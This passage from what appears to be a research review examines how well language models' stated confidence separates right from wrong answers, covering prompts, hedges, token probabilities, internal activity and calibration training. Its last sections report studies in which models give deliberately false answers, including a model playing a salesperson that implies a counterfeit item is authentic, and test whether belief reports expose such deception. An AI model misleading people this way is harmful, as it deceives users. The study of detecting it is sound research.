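Some of the gain may come from Kale's 450-token cap on the models' output, which is short for a step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem. If the cap cut off some of Claude's solutions before they reached an answer, the scorer would have marked them wrong, and Claude could easily have recognised them as unfinished. When answering the first question, Claude couldn't have predicted this unless it knew about the cap and how long its solution would be. An AUROC for completed solutions alone would show how much of the rise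 from 0.50 to 0.79 remains.

The other gains are smaller, and none is clear from the separate intervals. A trivia answer is often just a name, so seeing it gives the model little information beyond what was in the question. The pattern was similar for 201 questions that native speakers wrote in Marathi about local events in the Indian state of Maharashtra. AUROC rose from 0.521 to 0.579 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.558 to 0.616 for Claude.

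After Claude solved the logic puzzles, its AUROC on them fell and its calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472. Kale suggests that a long chain of reasoning can create false certainty. This is plausible, since a wrong argument can raise a model's confidence in its answer. But the fall in AUROC is only about 1.9 standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent, and confirming it would require a paired comparison.

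Reading its answer helps a model judge it only if the faults are visible. Kale had two people classify 200 wrong answers from both models. For answers with invented facts or misused theorems, the models' average confidence was 84% before solving and still 76% afterwards. An invented fact can look like a real one, so the finished answer gives the model little reason to doubt it.

### Asking for a distribution over answers

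A model that rates a single answer may not account for good alternatives. Suppose it judges two diagnoses equally plausible and picks one. If it rates only that diagnosis, it can report 90% without contradicting itself. If it has to divide 100% among all the possible diagnoses, it can give each of the two at most 50%.

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared three versions of the confidence question. The model had to give either one answer with its confidence, two guesses with a probability for each, or several possible answers with probabilities that summed to 1. On open-ended questions, the third version also included "None of the above" to cover any answer the model hadn't listed. The model reasoned step by step in all three versions, and its final answer was the one with the highest probability.

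The table shows average AUROC on three multiple-choice tests, two of them medical, and on two sets of open-ended questions.

| Model | Questions | One answer | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Multiple choice | 0.648 | 0.734 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1 | Open-ended | 0.679 | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Multiple choice | 0.689 | 0.707 | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open-ended | 0.712 | 0.671 | 0.731 |
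| Qwen3-30B | Multiple choice | 0.656 | 0.645 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-30B | Open-ended | 0.626 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| Qwen3-4B | Multiple choice | 0.658 | 0.655 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-4B | Open-ended | 0.645 | 0.640 | 0.681 |

The distribution had the highest AUROC in every row, though some differences were small. GPT-4.1 gained most on multiple choice. Its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.812 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 0.551 to 0.656 on a set of very difficult medical questions. GPT-5 mini, which reasons at length before it answers, gained less. Its average AUROC was 0.778 with the distribution and 0.760 with a single answer. Perhaps its ordinary reasoning already includes some comparison of the options.

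The models answered again under each version, so their errors may have fallen on different questions, even though accuracy stayed within about two percentage points in most comparisons. A distribution may also produce a wider range of numbers and therefore fewer ties. The paper's printed AUROC formula gives ties no credit, which would heavily penalize saturated reports. The software probably counted ties in the usual way, because saturated reports would otherwise have scored far below 0.5.

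Tests of each part of the prompt suggest that the scores of rival answers matter. When Wang and colleagues dropped the rule that the probabilities must sum to 1, GPT-4.1's AUROC on multiple choice fell from 0.760 to 0.680. Dividing the top answer's score by the sum of all the scores raised it to 0.750. Unlike relabelling a single report, this division can change the ranking because it uses the scores of the other answers. For example, an answer scored at 90% with a rival at 80% becomes 53%, while an answer scored at 80% with a rival at 10% becomes 89%.

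GPT-4.1's replies therefore contained useful information that the top score left out and simple arithmetic could recover. But the same arithmetic lowered AUROC on open-ended questions from 0.733 to 0.674. For these questions, the model has to generate the competing answers itself, and its scores for an incomplete list may be unreliable. Removing "None of the above" also lowered AUROC on those questions, from 0.718 to 0.688 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.681 to 0.597 for Qwen3-4B.

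A longer prompt that told models to consider other approaches and list their uncertainties brought no further improvement. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from requiring models to produce a distribution, not from more detailed instructions.

The method failed on olympiad mathematics. When Qwen3-4B gave a distribution instead of rating one answer, its AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.653 and its accuracy from 73% to 67%. A step-by-step calculation usually leads to one result, so the model has no alternative answers ready, and having to invent some may distract it. Training with rewards for accurate confidence removed the gap, raising AUROC to about 0.78 with either question.

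### Asking for words instead of numbers

Hedges such as "probably" or "I'm not certain" are another way to report confidence, but researchers must turn them into scores before calculating AUROC. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to do this: use values that people have assigned to each phrase, learn the values from a sample of scored answers, or ask another model to interpret the whole reply. It also warns that hedges may reflect a learned communication style rather than the model's actual uncertainty.

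In the largest comparison of verbal and numeric confidence, verbal confidence seems to discriminate better. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, gave MMLU-Pro questions to 80 models. In one prompt, they asked for a short explanation, an answer, hedges wherever the model was uncertain, and a confidence number from 0 to 100. They then removed the number and had Llama 4 Maverick rate how confident the rest of the reply sounded. They report that this rating had an AUROC roughly 10% higher on average than the next best method, but the advantage varied greatly.

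| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the number | AUROC of the judged wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 26% | 0.495 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53% | 0.611 | 0.737 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 64% | 0.712 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 0.776 | 0.741 |

The number and the wording come from the same reply, so the two scores concern the same answers. If the wording has a higher AUROC, the reply contained information that the number left out, but that information needn't be in the hedges. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the required format or omitted hedges, and that the judge tended to give those replies low confidence. Many of those replies were also wrong, so the wording's score partly measured how well a model followed instructions.

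The judge may also have noticed errors in the explanations. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, answered 79% of the same questions correctly, so it could often have recognised a weaker model's mistake. It was told to judge only how certain the reply sounded, but a model may not be able to ignore what it knows. This would explain why the advantage is large for weak models and disappears for models about as accurate as the judge. Tao and colleagues checked that the judge ranks phrases such as "highly likely" and "doubtful" sensibly, but they used statements whose truth it couldn't know. A better check would be to remove the hedges from the replies and score them again. If AUROC stayed high, the judge would be using its own knowledge to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

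The results also leave out an average of 17% of replies, because the software couldn't extract an answer or a confidence score from them. This comparison gives little reason to expect current models to discriminate better when they report confidence in words than in numbers.

Training can make hedges more informative. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) fine-tuned a model to hedge, and the model's hedges outperformed numerical confidence on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. This result came from training the model rather than changing the question. The study also found that people differ widely in how much confidence they read into the same phrase, so replacing each phrase with its average rating loses some of what readers take from it.

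Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, keep these differences by representing a hedged statement as a distribution of the probabilities readers might infer from it. Three small language models stand in for the readers. The system then adjusts the average of this distribution to match observed accuracy, finds hedges that convey the adjusted confidence, and has a model rewrite the answer with them.

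The adjustment step can improve calibration, but it can't improve AUROC if it keeps the scores in the same order. The rewriting step can only put an existing signal into words. When Yeh and colleagues used agreement among 20 sampled answers as the signal, the new hedges could carry information that the original wording lacked, but that information came from the repeated sampling. They acknowledge that the quality of the signal limits how good the hedges can be.

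### Recovered information or new evidence?

A higher AUROC after a change of question doesn't show whether the model already had the extra information. To test this for a change of scale, a researcher could store the model's answers and ask for its confidence in each one on both a 0 to 20 and a 0 to 100 scale. If token probabilities are available, the researcher could also calculate the probability-weighted score of Merdjanovska and colleagues on the 0 to 100 scale. If this score discriminates as well as the 0 to 20 reports, the shorter scale probably just recovered information hidden by the model's tendency to report round numbers.

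Asking a model for more fine-grained confidence reports might not close the AUROC gap between verbalized and token-probability confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that each measure helped predict when a model would abstain, even after accounting for the other, so verbalized confidence is not just a less fine-grained version of token-probability confidence.

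If asking for a distribution over answers improves discrimination, a researcher could test why by showing the model a stored answer and a list of rival answers, then asking for one probability. If this works as well as asking for the whole distribution, seeing the rivals is enough. If it doesn't, the model may need to score each rival and make the numbers sum to 1. A control with the same amount of reasoning but no rivals would show whether extra computation alone explains the gain.

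The amount of reasoning a model does after a new confidence question matters, because it may solve the problem again before reporting its confidence. The report then draws on a second attempt, so a higher AUROC doesn't establish that the model had information about the error when it first answered.

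## Do models hold information about their errors that their reports leave out?

A better prompt can recover information about errors only if the model has that information. To check, researchers compare a model's stated confidence with other signals from the same model, such as token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and activity inside the network. If one of these signals separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, the reports leave out usable information, and another prompt might recover it.

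A prompt may not be able to close such a gap. Researchers measure these signals from outside the model, sometimes after fitting a formula to thousands of answers they have already graded, and the model may have no way to report them.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, verbalized confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token-probability confidence did. Four models answered four-option factual questions, then rated their answers on a ten-level scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". Both confidence measures cover the same answers, so the gap can't be due to differences in which answers were wrong.

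Recalibration doesn't close the gap either. The researchers fitted a non-decreasing curve to the verbal reports on 1,000 other questions. Such a curve can't move an answer above one that the model reported with higher confidence, so it does little to improve AUROC.

The token probabilities received a different adjustment, which could account for some of their advantage. The researchers divided the scores behind the probabilities by a constant (4.1 for GPT-4o). With four options, this can change AUROC, although the paper treats it as unaffected. Suppose a model gives its answer to one question 65% and splits the rest evenly among the other three options. On another question, it gives its answer 60% and a single rival nearly all the rest. The adjustment lowers the first answer to about 34% and the second to about 50%, which reverses their order.

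Ties could also account for some of the gap, since the scale has only ten labels. But the two signals also ranked the answers differently, with a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an even weaker link. An answer's token probabilities explained 4.9% of the variation in verbalized confidence from the same run, and 8.4% when the model rated the stored answer in a separate run.

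Stated confidence can look better in studies of calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The two had similar calibration errors, though the error for stated confidence was often slightly lower, and token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated values. Similar calibration errors are compatible with a gap in AUROC.

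*Causal Evidence* also fitted linear formulas to Gemma 3 27B's internal activity just before it answered. These explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence, and the paper concludes that each measure reflects only part of a richer internal representation. But a formula fitted to the same activity to predict whether the answer was right did no better than the token probabilities (AUROC 0.59 versus 0.62). On these questions, Gemma seems to hold little information about its errors beyond what its token probabilities already show, at least in a form that a linear formula can find.

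### The token score depends on its context

The text before the answer can determine whether stated confidence or token probabilities look like the better signal. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probabilities averaged 0.568 when read after the bare question and 0.757 when read after the original prompt. Switching between these two texts changed which signal was better in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the confidence intervals supported the reversal in eight of those 13.

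Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short answer. When the answer followed the bare question, stated confidence led the token probabilities by 0.134. Adding the instruction put the token probabilities ahead by 0.019, and the full prompt, which asks for a probability, extended their lead to 0.055. A likely reason is that a chat model often answers a bare question in a full sentence, so the probability of a two-word answer depends partly on whether the model would reply so briefly.

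Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this problem. When models saw the options and answered with a single letter, the context changed the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better. The models in *Causal Evidence* answered with an option number, and the researchers read its probability under the prompt that produced it, so the gap there is more trustworthy than a similar gap on open-ended questions would be.

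On open-ended questions, token probabilities also reflect both whether an answer is true and how familiar its wording is. In the temperature study, Cacioli compared the probability each model assigned to the listed correct answers with the probability it assigned to its own wrong answers. In most conditions d_a was about 0, so the models gave the correct answers no higher probability than their own mistakes. When the wrong answers were picked at random instead, d_a was 1.7 to 3.4. Cacioli concludes that the models have a real signal of truth, which the fluency of their own errors hides. But a random wrong answer may not fit the question, and a model can give "Portugal" a low probability as the name of a composer without having any information about who the composer was.

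### Agreement among answers and internal activity

Agreement among repeated answers often separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Ghosh and colleagues tested small Qwen2.5 models and found nearly the same pooled calibration error for three signals: 0.036 for verbalized confidence, 0.037 for a signal from internal activity, and 0.043 for agreement among ten answers. The differences could easily be due to chance. The pooled figures also cover different sets of questions, because usable verbal reports existed for only about half as many questions as the other signals did.

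The next table adds the internal signal to the earlier comparison on the 842 questions for which all three signals were available.

| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal activity | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Because 28% of the answers were correct, a perfect signal would have a resolution of 0.202. Agreement reached 31% of that maximum, and verbalized confidence reached 16%. Agreement had the worst calibration but the best Brier score.

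Part of every signal's resolution probably comes from separating easy test sets from hard ones. The raw verbal and internal signals were almost uncorrelated (0.09), but the correlation rose to 0.83 after Ghosh and colleagues calibrated them separately for each combination of model and test set. They attribute this mostly to differences in difficulty between those combinations. Computing an AUROC for each combination would show how much of the ranking comes from differences between individual answers.

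Agreement among ten answers is also an unfair standard for a single report, because measuring it takes about ten times as much computation and the model has no access to the other nine answers when it states its confidence. The internal signal is a closer test because it comes from the network's state before the model writes anything. However, Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict whether the ten answers would disagree, not whether the model was right. For factual questions, the signal from the network's first layers could often predict disagreement, but in nine of 11 cases a simple classifier given only the words of the question did about as well. The early signal may therefore reflect the kind of question asked.

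*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* gives more direct evidence of a gap because Cacioli trained the internal signal to predict correctness. Gemma 3 4B answered 1,000 trivia questions, and 97.7% of its confidence reports were 95% or higher.

| Signal from Gemma 3 4B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.554 |
| Spread of probabilities for the first word of the answer | 0.701 |
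| Internal activity in the last layer | 0.805 |
| Internal activity in a middle layer | 0.837 |

The second row required no training, so the model's own output probabilities held information that its reports lacked. The figures for internal activity are harder to interpret because Cacioli fitted those formulas to 2,000 other questions with known answers, and the formulas may reflect which topics Gemma tends to get wrong. A classifier given only the text of the questions, like the one Ghosh and colleagues used, would show how much of the 0.80 depends on the model's internal state.

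The study also lists an AUROC of 0.999 for the consistency of ten answers, but Cacioli measured consistency by counting how many of the ten were correct. That requires the answer key, so the model couldn't have used this signal.

### What pushes stated confidence up

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a model that inflate its reported confidence. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then state their confidence from 0 to 99. They measured each model's tendency towards high confidence by comparing the scores it gave to high numbers, such as 90, with those it gave to low numbers, such as 10, just before it wrote its report.

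For each wrong answer, they then replaced the model's answer in the conversation with the correct one, changing nothing else. They selected the cases where this sharply reduced the preference for high numbers and traced the reduction to individual components. Most of the important ones were in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components for one question set were also in the top ten for both other sets. Removing the 3,000 most important of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

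One might expect these components to respond to the truth of the answer, but a control experiment on Qwen suggests otherwise.

| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|
| True answer | −8.5 |
| True answer in another accepted form | −8.2 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.7 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | −8.7 |

The preference fell because the model had not chosen the new answer, and it fell by about the same amount whether that answer was true, plausible or absurd. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components raise confidence in whatever answer the model has chosen.

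This conclusion applies to the cases the researchers selected. In other cases, the true answer raised confidence. When they traced those cases, the ten most important components were all different from the first ten. The new ten could include a part of the network that responds to truth.

Kim and Kang found a similar bias in larger models toward their own answers by asking them to rate answers supplied in the prompt. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own answer 4.4 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. Across all questions, models gave the correct answer more confidence than a plausible wrong one in 32% of pairs, the same in 46%, and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, they favoured the correct answer 55% of the time, barely better than chance. If commitment to an answer raises a model's confidence in it,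 that may help explain why models discriminate better when they have to divide their confidence among rival answers.

Zhao and colleagues also weakened the inflating components while the model reported its confidence. On one question set, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.570 to 0.020. They don't report AUROC, but their Brier scores suggest that the strongest corrections harmed discrimination. Raising the correction strength from 0.5 to 0.6 improved calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since the answers were the same, the most likely explanation is lower resolution, meaning that the reports moved closer to the model's average accuracy and distinguished less well between right and wrong answers.

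### Does instruction training move only the threshold?

Training can affect both the threshold and discrimination. Developers make an assistant by training a base model, which only continues text, to follow instructions. Cacioli compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3-8B on trivia questions at a temperature of 1, using token-probability confidence. They differed by only 0.055 in d_a but by 0.48 in the criterion, c. Cacioli takes this as a sign that instruction training mainly changed the model's response policy rather than its discrimination.

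Other figures from the same study don't support such a clean division.

| Measure | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| d_a at temperature 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| d_a at temperature 1.0 | 1.45 | 1.39 |
| AUROC at temperature 0.1 | 0.751 | 0.738 |
| AUROC at temperature 1.0 | 0.836 | 0.773 |

At the temperature Cacioli chose, the base model had a clearly higher AUROC, and at the lowest temperature the instruction-trained model had a much higher d_a, so the near-equality holds for only one measure at one temperature. The two versions also gave different answers, and the comparison doesn't include stated confidence, so it can't show how instruction training affects a model's reports.

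### Training models to report their errors

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence doesn't necessarily teach it to recognise errors. Wang and colleagues, whose rewards left Qwen3-8B's AUROC no higher, trace the failure to saturation. In this kind of training, the model learns only from the reports it happens to produce. If it gives a confidence value i with probability π, the pressure to use that value more or less often is:

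π × (expected reward for i − average reward)

When π is close to zero, the pressure is also close to zero, however high the reward would be. Before training, three models reported confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. They therefore had few chances to learn when low confidence is rewarded.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues first showed the model a wide range of confidence values. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem and set each solution's target confidence to the average of its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the 50 that were right. If 60% of the solutions to a problem were right, a right one got a target of 80% and a wrong one a target of 30%. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of examples for each target, without training it to imitate the wrong solutions. Starting from this model,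 all five reward methods they tested produced better discrimination and calibration, with similar accuracy.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports Cacioli's preregistered attempt to fine-tune Gemma 3 4B on confidence targets based on ten sampled answers, from 5% when none was right to 95% when all were. The plan kept only questions for which the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers, but this removed almost every low target. With almost no low targets left, fine-tuning lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, the experiment stopped there and counted as a failure.

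Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in random order scored 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the gain. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7%. Because Cacioli made this change after seeing the first result, the second result needs replication.

Even in the successful run, much of the gain may come from a better-placed threshold. After training, Gemma reported either 5% or 95% confidence for nearly all its answers, in almost equal numbers. Its published accuracy at the two levels implies that 78% of right answers and 23% of wrong ones received the high report, which gives a type-2 d-prime of about 1.5. With the same evidence but a threshold low enough for 98% of answers to receive the high report, as they did before training, a two-level report would have an AUROC of only about 0.52. Gemma may therefore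 have had equally good evidence before training and learned to use the low end of the scale. The internal activity measured before training is consistent with this.

Some training improves discrimination by more than a moved threshold can explain. Park and colleagues made copies of a model with small random changes to its weights, scored them, and moved the weights towards the best copies. A copy earned two points for a right answer it had reported knowing, one point for any answer it had reported not knowing, and nothing for a wrong answer it had reported knowing. Across five small open models, type-2 d-prime rose from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02.

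The clearest case is Qwen2.5 1.5B, because its accuracy hardly changed (43% before and 42% after). Its published results imply these rates:

| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Said it knew, answer right | Said it knew, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58% | 50% |
| After training | 58% | 23% |

A higher threshold would have lowered both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but the false-alarm rate fell by more than half while the hit rate stayed the same. The model may still have got different questions wrong after training, and it reported in a separate conversation whether it knew the answer, without seeing what it had answered. But it probably didn't just memorise which trivia topics it knew. When Park and colleagues taught a model invented facts before this training, its reports about those facts improved too, although the training had included no questions about whether it knew them.

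### Differences between subjects

A model's stated confidence also reveals more about its errors in some subjects than in others. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli sorted the multiple-choice questions into six groups. The 33 models, tested in March and April 2026, included Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

| Subject group | Average AUROC | Models for which it ranked first | Models for which it ranked last |
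|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

Applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting came first in all 500 resamples of the questions. Their lead over factual recall could be due to chance, but their lead over the other four groups was significant. The models were least accurate on applied subjects (83%) and most accurate on the humanities (92%), so easier questions don't explain their lead.

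Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on a specific fact, so a model that lacks the fact may have a clear sign that it is missing, while a formal argument can go wrong even when each step looks plausible. The study didn't examine the models' internal activity, so this remains a hypothesis.

The averages describe individual models poorly. Cacioli randomly split the questions in half and compared each model's pattern across the six groups between the two halves. The patterns typically correlated at only 0.16, whereas the models' overall AUROCs correlated at 0.87. Accurate models make too few errors for a reliable breakdown by group. For example, GPT-5.4's AUROC on formal reasoning was 0.539, with a 95% interval from 0.452 to 0.631. Its overall AUROC was 0.649, well below the 0.792 of Claude Opus 4.7 and the 0.765 of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

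A model may have information about its errors in a subject even when its confidence reports score poorly there, since another way of asking can give a very different result. Twenty of the models also took a separate test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer. The rank correlation between their AUROCs on the two tests was zero. The tests also used different questions, so the form of report may not explain all of the disagreement. Researchers would need token probabilities or internal activity for the same answers to tell whether confidence reports score poorly in formal reasoning because the models have little information about their errors or because the reports leave it out.

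## What happens to confidence reports when a model misleads?

A model may give a false answer without being mistaken, because the prompt asks for one or because it is playing a salesperson with something to hide. High confidence in such an answer could mean that the model takes it to be true, or only that it would argue for it.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models about belief and commitment separately. Belief is the model's stated likelihood that its answer is factually correct. Commitment is how firmly the model says it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not the answer is true. Belief is a form of verbalized confidence, but commitment isn't, because a false claim can be easy to defend. A general question such as "How confident are you?" may mix the two. Kumaran found that verbalized confidence predicts whether a model will stand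 by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right, which suggests that such questions often do mix them.

### Five prompts and a judge

Asad and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, three open models of moderate size. After each answer, in the same reply, the model chose one of ten phrases for its commitment and one of ten for its belief. The researchers converted the phrases to scores from 0.05 to 0.95.

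The questions came from three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime supplied 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each, and DeceptionBench supplied 300 scenarios with conflicting motives or outside pressure. The other 334 questions came from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy and tests whether models lie under pressure.

Another model, GPT-5-Nano, judged whether each response was deceptive. It saw the question, a reference answer, and Qwen's reasoning and final answer, but not the two reports at the end. It was told to flag a response only if there was clear evidence that Qwen was trying to make someone believe something materially false. Honest errors, refusals and openly harmful advice didn't count. The table shows the five prompts and the share of Qwen's responses that the judge flagged.

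| Prompt | What it asks for | ThoughtCrime | DeceptionBench | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | An answer | 0% | 47% | 27% |
| Persuasive | The answer the model believes correct, delivered persuasively | 0% | 47% | 28% |
| Plain falsehood | An incorrect answer, stated plainly | 89% | 98% | 67% |
| Credible falsehood | An incorrect answer that appears honest | 73% | 90% | 69% |
| Inflated falsehood | The same, with maximum certainty | 64% | 91% | 70% |

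Qwen misled on ThoughtCrime only when instructed to give an incorrect answer, but it often misled without that instruction on the other two benchmarks.

### Commitment can rise while belief stays low

The clearest contrast is between the last two prompts, which differ only in whether they demand certainty. On ThoughtCrime, the demand raised Qwen's average commitment to its deceptive answers from 0.44 to 0.85, while its average belief went from 0.07 to 0.05. Commitment rose for all three models on all three benchmarks, and average belief never changed by more than 0.035.

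When the prompt demanded certainty, Qwen's commitment score for its deceptive answers was 0.84, the same as for its honest answers under the neutral prompt, so the commitment scores alone would not have revealed the deception. Its belief score was 0.05 for the deceptive answers and 0.90 for the honest ones.

The wording of the reply format may explain part of this contrast. The inflated prompt told the model to report the highest confidence category it could justify. The commitment field was called "Confidence" and the belief field "Truth Confidence", so the model may just have applied the instruction to the field whose name matched. Swapping the names would test this.

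The rise in commitment can't be classed as a pure threshold shift either, because that would require honest answers for comparison under both prompts, and both prompts ask for false ones. An unflagged answer under these prompts may be a refusal or a false answer that the model openly labels as false.

A milder change of style had a smaller effect. One prompt asked for a plainly stated falsehood, and another asked for a falsehood that appeared honest. Among questions that drew a deceptive answer under both prompts, commitment was higher under the second in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 0.26. Belief changed by less than 0.03.

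Commitment is also somewhat related to how answers affect readers. Asad and colleagues showed people pairs of deceptive answers to the same question and asked which was more likely to influence their thinking. Excluding ties, people chose the answer with the higher commitment score 37 times out of 47. But one answer in each pair came from the original Qwen and the other from a fine-tuned version, so the answers may have differed in other ways that mattered to readers. In a separate test with 231 responses, commitment correlated at only 0.32 with how confident people thought the response sounded.

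### Misleading without an instruction to lie

In one DeceptionBench scenario, the model plays a salesperson who must convince customers that a counterfeit luxury item is authentic. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen proposed a description that would suggest the item was authentic without saying so. It gave this answer a commitment of 0.75 and a belief of 0.05.

To test whether low belief is a general sign of deception, Asad and colleagues calculated AUROC for separating flagged from unflagged answers, rather than wrong from right ones. The table gives the results for low belief, low commitment, commitment minus belief, and a token-probability measure. The token-probability measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false" when shown its answer in a new conversation.

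| Model | Benchmark | Low belief | Low commitment | Commitment minus belief | Low probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | DeceptionBench | 0.884 | 0.732 | 0.756 | 0.710 |
| Qwen | MASK | 0.864 | 0.723 | 0.823 | 0.856 |
| GLM | DeceptionBench | 0.716 | 0.558 | 0.705 | 0.643 |
| GLM | MASK | 0.825 | 0.649 | 0.819 | 0.642 |
| GPT-OSS | DeceptionBench | 0.600 | 0.504 | 0.476 | – |
| GPT-OSS | MASK | 0.677 | 0.543 | 0.653 | – |

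Low belief was the best detector of flagged answers in every row. For Qwen and GLM, commitment exceeded belief on average in flagged answers but not in unflagged ones, yet commitment minus belief was a worse detector than belief alone. Commitment was also somewhat lower in flagged answers, so subtracting belief from it cancels part of the signal.

The average probability of the words in the response did worse than the belief report for Qwen and GLM. It did better for GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, with an AUROC of 0.754, but the scores for the two measures were calculated on different sets of answers. Only 106 of GPT-OSS's 256 unflagged answers on DeceptionBench had a usable belief report, and at most 33 answers were flagged.

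Two other models gave mixed results. DeepSeek-R1 behaved like Qwen, with an average belief of 0.21 for flagged MASK answers and 0.84 for unflagged ones. The much newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash misled on only about 5% of the DeceptionBench questions. Seven of its flagged answers had usable reports under the neutral prompt, with an average belief of 0.89. Seven answers are too few to prove much, but they don't support the idea that low belief would expose deception in newer models.

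### Does a persuasive prompt move only the threshold?

The neutral and persuasive prompts are this study's closest test for a threshold shift, because neither asks for a falsehood. A pure shift towards higher belief would raise the reports for both flagged and unflagged answers and leave AUROC unchanged.

Asad and colleagues say their AUROC figures cover both prompts, but the answer counts match the neutral prompt alone. They don't report a separate AUROC for the persuasive prompt, so readers can compare only averages.

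| Model and benchmark | Prompt | Belief, flagged | Belief, unflagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | Neutral | 0.348 | 0.808 | 0.460 |
| | Persuasive | 0.420 | 0.881 | 0.461 |
| Qwen, MASK | Neutral | 0.255 | 0.714 | 0.459 |
| | Persuasive | 0.393 | 0.744 | 0.351 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | Neutral | 0.582 | 0.803 | 0.221 |
| | Persuasive | 0.600 | 0.841 | 0.241 |
| GLM, MASK | Neutral | 0.260 | 0.748 | 0.488 |
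| | Persuasive | 0.389 | 0.741 | 0.352 |

Qwen's results on DeceptionBench are consistent with a pure threshold shift, because belief rose by 0.07 in both groups and the difference between them hardly changed. But on MASK, the difference shrank by more than 0.1 for both models, so the persuasive prompt may have made belief a poorer sign of deception.

Some of this rise in belief may come from new answers, because the models answered the questions again under the persuasive prompt, which also asked for the answer they believed correct. GLM's average belief on flagged answers rose by 0.129, but it rose by only 0.006 on the 16 MASK questions where the judge flagged GLM under both prompts. Most of GLM's rise therefore probably came from a change in which answers the judge flagged. For Qwen, belief rose by 0.121 on the 38 questions flagged under both prompts, almost as much as its average rose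 across all flagged answers, so a change in which questions were flagged can't be the main reason.

Averages can't distinguish a threshold shift from real discrimination, but the researchers could calculate the missing AUROC from the responses they already have. A stricter test would compare the two prompts on the same stored answers.

### Why the pooled figure reaches 0.99

Asad and colleagues also report an AUROC of up to 0.99 for belief when they combine the answers from all five prompts. The highest value is for GPT-OSS on ThoughtCrime, where the judge flagged none of the model's 195 answers under the neutral and persuasive prompts and 287 of its 290 answers under the three falsehood prompts.

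In these data, the prompt almost completely determines whether an answer is deceptive. A signal that showed only whether the prompt had asked for a falsehood would also have an AUROC of 0.99, even with no information about the individual answer. The researchers acknowledge that pooled figures partly reflect differences between prompts, the same confound described earlier for pooled confidence reports.

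Pooling prompts can also lower the AUROC. For Qwen on MASK, the AUROC of low belief was 0.864 under the neutral prompt and 0.797 for all prompts combined. Under the falsehood prompts, many unflagged answers also had very low belief, so they were hard to distinguish from flagged ones. The neutral-prompt results are a better guide to whether belief can reveal deception when the model wasn't told to deceive.

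### What the flags measure

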